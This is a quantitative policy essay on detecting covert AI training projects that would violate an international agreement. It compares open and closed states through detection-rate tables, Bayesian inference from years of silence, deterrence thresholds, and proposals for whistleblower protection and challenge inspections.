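Suppose an open state and a closed state each run a secret training project of the same size, violating an agreement both have signed. "Detection" here means the rival obtains proof.

| Channel | Open state, detections per year | Closed state, detections per year | Reason for any difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Insiders and press | 0.25 | 0.03 | Staff can talk and travel more freely in the open state |
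| Legislature | 0.10 | 0 | Only the open state's legislature can demand records |
| Foreign intelligence | 0.15 | 0.15 | Assumed equal |
| Physical traces | 0.20 | 0.15 | Permits and utility records are easier to get in the open state |
| Total | 0.70 | 0.33 | |

Under these assumptions, the rival has a 50% chance of catching the open state within one year (1 − exp(−0.70)) and a 28% chance of catching the closed state (1 − exp(−0.33)).

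| Assumptions | Open state | Closed state |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rates above, one year | 50% | 28% |
| Rates above, two years | 75% | 48% |
| Automation cuts the insider rate tenfold, one year | 38% | 26% |
| Inspections add 0.40 to each total, one year | 67% | 52% |
| Insider and legislature rates from past programs, one year | 32% | 26% |

Automation cuts the gap between the two states roughly in half, because the open state's insider rate was much higher and had further to fall. Inspections help most against the closed state, raising its total chance of being caught to 0.73, slightly more than the open state's total without inspections.

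The last row uses rates from the historical cases and shows how much the example depends on two generous guesses about the open state. If 750 people knew about each project, an insider rate of 0.25 would mean one disclosure for every 3,000 person-years. Of the secrets compared earlier, only the FBI's bad forensic science leaked that fast. At the rate of Israel's Dimona reactor, 750 people would produce about 0.01 disclosures a year. The legislature's rate of 0.10 also seems too high given the American and Swedish record of about 40 years without a discovery, which fits 0.02 better. With these two lower rates, the open state's total falls from 0.70 to 0.38. The Soviet insider rate lowers the closed state's total only from 0.33 to 0.30.

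So the open state's disadvantage could be 22 percentage points or only six, depending mostly on how readily its AI staff would leak. American AI employees would probably leak more readily than Dimona's staff did, but a government staffing a secret project would presumably avoid people who sign open letters.

The assumption that foreign intelligence does equally well against both states is also a guess. The rival would have to raise its yearly detection rate against the closed state from 0.15 to 0.52 to close the whole gap. One reader who replied to the AI Futures Project put the chance that espionage would uncover a covert project at over 70%, in a world where the great powers had already dismantled the AI chip industry. The reader gave no time limit. At 0.15 a year, foreign intelligence alone would need eight years to reach 70%.

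### What silence proves

After some years of an agreement in which nobody has found a violation, each side has to decide how much the silence is worth. Bayes' theorem gives the answer. If p is the chance that the state was cheating from the start, and λ is the total detection rate, the chance that it is cheating after T silent years is

p exp(−λT) / (p exp(−λT) + 1 − p)

If each state starts with a 10% chance of cheating, three years without detection lower that chance to 1.3% for the open state and 4.0% for the closed one. Of 10,000 closed states, 1,000 would cheat, and 372 of these would still be undetected after three years. Those 372 would look the same as the 9,000 honest states, so 372 of the remaining 9,372 would be cheating. Among open states, 122 of the remaining 9,122 would be cheating.

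A lack of signs of covert training is therefore some evidence that a closed state isn't doing any, but weaker evidence than it would be for an open state. Inspections at the rate of 0.40 would lower the closed state's figure to 1.2%, about the same as the open state's without inspections.

The starting probability of cheating probably shouldn't be the same for both states. A government that expects to escape detection has more reason to cheat, so the probability should start higher for a state that is harder to watch. If the closed state's chance of cheating starts at 20%, three years without evidence of cheating lower it to 8.5%. A rival would then distrust the closed state partly because it could not see what the state was doing and partly because it thought secrecy would tempt the state to cheat.

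These figures also assume that the secret project has been running for all three years. A project that started last month has had hardly any time to leak. If a state can start cheating whenever it likes, the chance that it is cheating never falls close to zero, however many years pass without a leak.

### When cheating pays

A government that thinks only about its own advantage will compare two outcomes. Let G be what it gains over compliance if it cheats and nobody stops it, and C what it loses if the rival catches it in time. If P is the chance of a catch in time, cheating pays on average when

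(1 − P)G > PC

which is the same as P < G/(G + C).

If the gain and the loss are equal, the threshold is 50%, and the open state in the example just reaches it after a year. If the gain is nine times the loss, the threshold is 90%, and neither state comes close to it in one year, even with inspections. A government might see the stakes this way if it believed that the first state to build superintelligence would permanently dominate the others, and that the only penalty for getting caught would be a return to the race it would otherwise have been in.

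Published models use much lower thresholds. In Gan's example, each country gets 2.5 units from cooperating, 3.2 from a secret advance that the rival does not answer, and 1.0 if the rival finds out and resumes the race. Cheating therefore gains a country 0.7 if it goes undetected and loses it 1.5 if it is detected, so a 32% chance of detection is enough to deter it. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a paper about devices inside chips that would enforce an agreement's rules, finds that an agreement is stable if a cheating state has less than a 74% chance of winning the race. If a cheating state wins whenever it escapes detection and loses otherwise, the detection threshold is 26%.

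Both results depend on how dangerous the race would be. The hardware paper assumes at least a 10% chance of catastrophe if states do not coordinate. Gan assumes a 40% chance if both countries race and 10% if both comply. Gan acknowledges that no evidence guides the values placed on survival and control.

The next table uses the rates from the example to show how long each state's project would have to run before its chance of detection reached a given threshold.

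| Threshold | Open state | Closed state | Closed state with inspections |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 26% | 5 months | 11 months | 5 months |
| 32% | 7 months | 14 months | 6 months |
| 50% | 12 months | 25 months | 11 months |
| 90% | 3.3 years | 7.0 years | 3.2 years |

Whether these times are short enough depends on how long a cheating state needs to win. In Gan's scenario, a follower that starts six months behind needs 12 months to catch up with a leader that has stopped. According to Astral Codex Ten, the AI Futures Project calculated that a state with the hidden 1.5% of computing power would need more than ten years to gain a decisive advantage. Even the closed state in the example has a 96% chance of being caught within ten years, which is enough to deter it at any of these thresholds, but its chance of being caught within one year is 28%.

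The two time estimates differ so much because they assume different ways of cheating. In Gan's estimate, the follower secretly resumes its whole national program, which would be very hard to hide. In the AI Futures Project's estimate, the cheater uses a small fraction of the world's chips and so progresses slowly. A cheater probably has to choose between a fast project and one that is hard to detect, and this tradeoff helps whoever is trying to catch it more than any difference between political systems does.

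Better algorithms could remove that choice. Alexander expects that a model that now takes a city-sized data center to train might one day need only a university department's computers, and that no agreement could then be enforced without trust. Another reader who replied to the AI Futures Project warned that if researchers on both sides discovered a very efficient way to build superintelligence, Washington and Beijing could each run it without the other knowing.

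The chance of being caught matters even if governments fear AI. Two governments that think superintelligence would kill everyone have no reason to build it, but they would agree on a lower limit, and each would still gain an advantage by going somewhat beyond it. Countries sometimes keep agreements even when breaking them would benefit them, but Germany broke the Treaty of Versailles and the Soviet Union broke the Biological Weapons Convention.

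### Detection that comes too late

Gan's main result is that the longer an agreement lasts, the less time there is to catch a cheat, because the follower's computing power keeps growing even if the follower trains no better models with it. A follower that cheats on the first day of a pause needs 12 months to catch up. If it waits one year, it needs 8.6 months, and if it waits two, it needs 5.7. In Gan's example, a country starts cheating after a year and its rival finds out ten months later. The rival has met a one-year detection standard, which was good enough at the start of the pause, but the cheat has already overtaken it.

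Suppose the closed state is the follower and Gan's 32% threshold applies. Without inspections, the rival has a 28% chance of catching it within the first 12 months, so cheating is slightly worthwhile from the beginning. With inspections, the chance is 52%, which deters the closed state until some time between months 18 and 24, when it could catch up too fast for that chance to deter it. Inspections that worked well when the agreement began would therefore need strengthening every year.

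The problem is worse when the two states are nearly equal. If the follower has as much computing power as the leader but is still six months behind in capability, Gan finds it can catch up in 4.4 months. Without inspections, a closed state has an 11% chance of being caught in that time, compared with 23% for an open state.

Governments also need time to act on what they find. If the rival takes three months to confirm its evidence and respond, it has to find a one-year project within the first nine months. Its chance of doing so is 41% if the project is in the open state and 22% if it is in the closed one. Western agencies watched Iran's plant at Fordow for several years before they disclosed it publicly, which suggests that three months is optimistic.

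### Channels that fail together

Adding up the rates assumes the channels are independent, but a government that picks its staff carefully will probably also be careful with its power lines and chip purchases.

Suppose that half of open states that cheat are careless, with a total detection rate of 1.30, and half are careful, with a rate of 0.10. The average is still 0.70, but the chance of detection within a year falls from 50% to 41%, and the chance that an open state is cheating after three silent years rises from 1.3% to 4.1%. If the closed state's detection rate is equally likely to be 0.61 or 0.05, the chance that it is cheating after three silent years rises from 4.0% to 5.4%. Silence is then weaker evidence that either state is complying, and the gap between them shrinks from 2.7 percentage points to 1.3. Most projects that go undetected for three years are careful ones, and further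 years of silence do little to rule those out.

Evidence from one channel can also lead analysts to check another, as when American analysts went back to their satellite images after hearing emigrants' stories about Sverdlovsk. This would mostly raise the open state's chance of being caught, since more leaks start there.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) points out that a rational cheat will pick whichever method inspectors cover worst, so the chance of catching a violation is roughly the chance of catching that method. A state could build a secret data center or misuse a declared one. If inspectors may enter only declared sites, the extra 0.40 in the example does not apply to a secret site, and the closed state's chance of detection there stays at 28%. The rule leaves out the possibility, noted in the paper, that a state might commit several smaller violations at once.

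### Detection that nobody punishes

The formula for deterrence counts every detection as a loss for the cheat, but the Allies knew about much of Germany's secret rearmament in the 1920s and did very little about it. If the rival would act on its proof only half the time, the chance that a one-year project ends in punishment is 25% for the open state and 14% for the closed one, both below the lowest threshold in the table.

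In Gan's model, the punishment is that the compliant country restarts its own AI program. It will do so only if it prefers racing to letting the cheat go ahead alone, which is not certain. The example works because the race is only moderately dangerous. The scenario behind the model has much higher risks, with an 80% chance of catastrophe if both countries race from the start. When Gan applies those risks, the leader prefers to keep waiting even after it has caught the follower. The follower knows this, so no amount of monitoring can deter it. The threat becomes believable only after about six months of safety research have made a race less dangerous. A government that signs an agreement because it fears a race may therefore be unwilling to enforce it by restarting one.

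Another punishment would be to bomb the secret data center. The reader who trusted espionage thought this very likely in a world that had already destroyed its chip industry. It seems much less likely between two nuclear powers that still have a lot to lose.

Ambiguous evidence makes punishment harder still. Suppose an honest state has a 5% chance each year of facing a mistaken accusation that looks well supported. If 10% of states cheat, such an accusation is right 53% of the time against an open state and 38% of the time against a closed one, because fewer of the closed state's real violations come to light. The open state may also attract more false accusations because its press prints more rumors, which would reduce the difference. With odds like these, a government might reasonably hesitate to end an agreement, let alone order a bombing. The AI Futures Project's range is for what China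 could hide without giving unambiguous evidence, so the United States might suspect much more than it could act on.

### Witnesses

Whistleblower provisions are an obvious remedy, because insiders supplied much of the evidence about past programs. An agreement could require each state to protect people who report violations, and could give them an international body to report to. In the United States, this would fill a gap for people working on classified projects.

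If the same rule doubled the rate at which insiders talk in both states, the open state's chance of detection within a year would rise from 50% to 61%, and the closed state's from 28% to 30%. The rule would widen the gap, even though it treats both states equally on paper, because it multiplies an insider rate that is already higher in the open state. Inspections, by contrast, add the same amount in both states. For the closed state's chance of detection to reach 45%, its insider rate would have to rise tenfold, to 0.30, which would require staff to believe that a foreign organization could protect them and their families from their own police.

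Protected interviews rely less on a witness's courage, because inspectors choose whom to see. Suppose 750 of a country's 30,000 AI specialists know about a secret project, and inspectors interview 100 specialists at random each year. They would meet an average of 2.5 who knew. If each of those had a 10% chance of giving the secret away, on purpose or by telling a clumsy lie, the interviews would add 0.25 detections a year, as much as the open state's insiders and press provide in the example.

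The state could defeat such interviews by leaving the project's staff off the list. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) therefore suggests tracking the people who have the skills to contribute to advanced AI or chipmaking, to confirm that they are not working on a secret national project. It puts their number at hundreds to thousands, which would be much easier to follow than the 30,000 in the example. If an expert could not account for the past year, that would be a useful clue, as the missing American physics papers were for Flyorov in 1942. Tracking would be easier to order in China than in the United States, where many of these people would object and some would sue, although their careers are mostly public anyway.

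Iraq is a discouraging precedent for private interviews. In November 2002 the UN Security Council gave inspectors the right to interview Iraqi scientists in private, and to take them and their families abroad to do so. The first scientists they approached agreed to talk only if an Iraqi official was present. Iraq had no weapons left to hide, so frank private interviews would have helped it, but the scientists were too frightened or too closely controlled to give them.

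### Challenge inspections

A challenge inspection is a short-notice visit to a site the other side has not declared. It is the part of an inspection system that could find a secret data center, so without it the 0.40 in the example would be far too high. Scher lists 28 ways to verify limits on AI research, including a group aimed at covert projects, and ranks them by informally weighing their benefits against drawbacks such as lost privacy.

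Inspectors still need to know where to go, so challenge inspections depend on tips from the other channels and mainly confirm suspicions. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes, as one source of tips, using financial intelligence to look for unexplained purchases of chips, raw materials and other data center components. Inspections and leaks would therefore help each other, and a state with more leaks would also give inspectors more useful places to search.

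States can be reluctant to demand inspections even when they have the right to. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, lets any member demand a challenge inspection of another, and no member did so in its first 25 years. An accusing state looks foolish if it is wrong and may reveal an intelligence source if it is right. Requiring each side to carry out a fixed number of inspections a year would avoid some of this, because an inspection would no longer amount to an accusation.

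### Whether an open state would accept equal inspection

The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued in 2020 that arms control is rare because monitoring good enough to reveal cheating also exposes a state to attack. An inspector who can confirm that a missile base holds only the permitted number of missiles also learns where they are. An agreement is possible only if some level of monitoring would deter cheating and still be safe for the state being monitored, and often no such level exists. They thought this was the main obstacle to controlling Iraq's weapons after 1991, and Iraq's fear that inspectors were spying for the Americans fits their account.

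Gan's model leaves out the danger of exposure and counts only the resources that monitoring uses. In the main example, cooperation can last almost 19 months. Halving the resources needed for monitoring extends this to nearly 32 months, and doubling them makes an agreement impossible from the first day. So if each government gave the danger of exposure as much weight as those resources, there would be no agreement.

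Inspectors checking for covert AI training would collect a list of every large data center, its power supply and perhaps its security arrangements. They might also learn how a company trains its models. A few large buildings full of chips are easy to bomb, and Iran says its nuclear sites cannot be inspected normally under threat of attack. Plan A appears to treat this vulnerability to attack partly as an advantage. One reader's reply to it mentions a proposal to put data centers in Mongolia, where China could bomb them if the deal broke down. A state that can destroy its rival's chips could use that ability to punish cheating or to win a war.

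Monitoring equipment for data centers might reduce the conflict. Alexander describes equipment, one or two years from being ready, that would show each side what the other's chips were doing. If it reported only whether a training run broke the rules, inspectors would not need to see the model or the company's methods, although the equipment would not hide the data center's location.

The United States has also resisted weapons inspections, though closed states are usually expected to be the ones that refuse, since they have more secrets and less practice at being watched. The 1998 US law implementing the Chemical Weapons Convention lets the president refuse an inspection that might threaten national security. In 2001, while running secret biodefense projects, the United States rejected a plan to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention, partly because it might expose defensive research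 and companies' secrets. Private companies own most American AI data centers and would have the money and the legal right to contest intrusive searches, while a Chinese company would have little choice but to accept them.

An American negotiator would still have good reason to accept equal inspection. In the example, inspections raise China's chance of catching the United States within a year from 50% to 67%, and the American chance of catching China from 28% to 52%. The United States gains more because it is the more open state, and China could already find out a lot about it without inspectors. China might therefore ask for something in return, such as fewer inspections on its own territory or a larger share of the computing power that the agreement allows.

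The argument is weaker if American AI staff would keep a secret as well as Dimona's did. The two states' chances of being caught would then start at 32% and 26%, and they would gain about equally from inspections. The argument would also fail to persuade anyone who wanted the United States to keep the option of cheating. A treaty needs the votes of two-thirds of the Senate, so 34 senators who wanted that option, or who distrusted Chinese inspectors, could block it.
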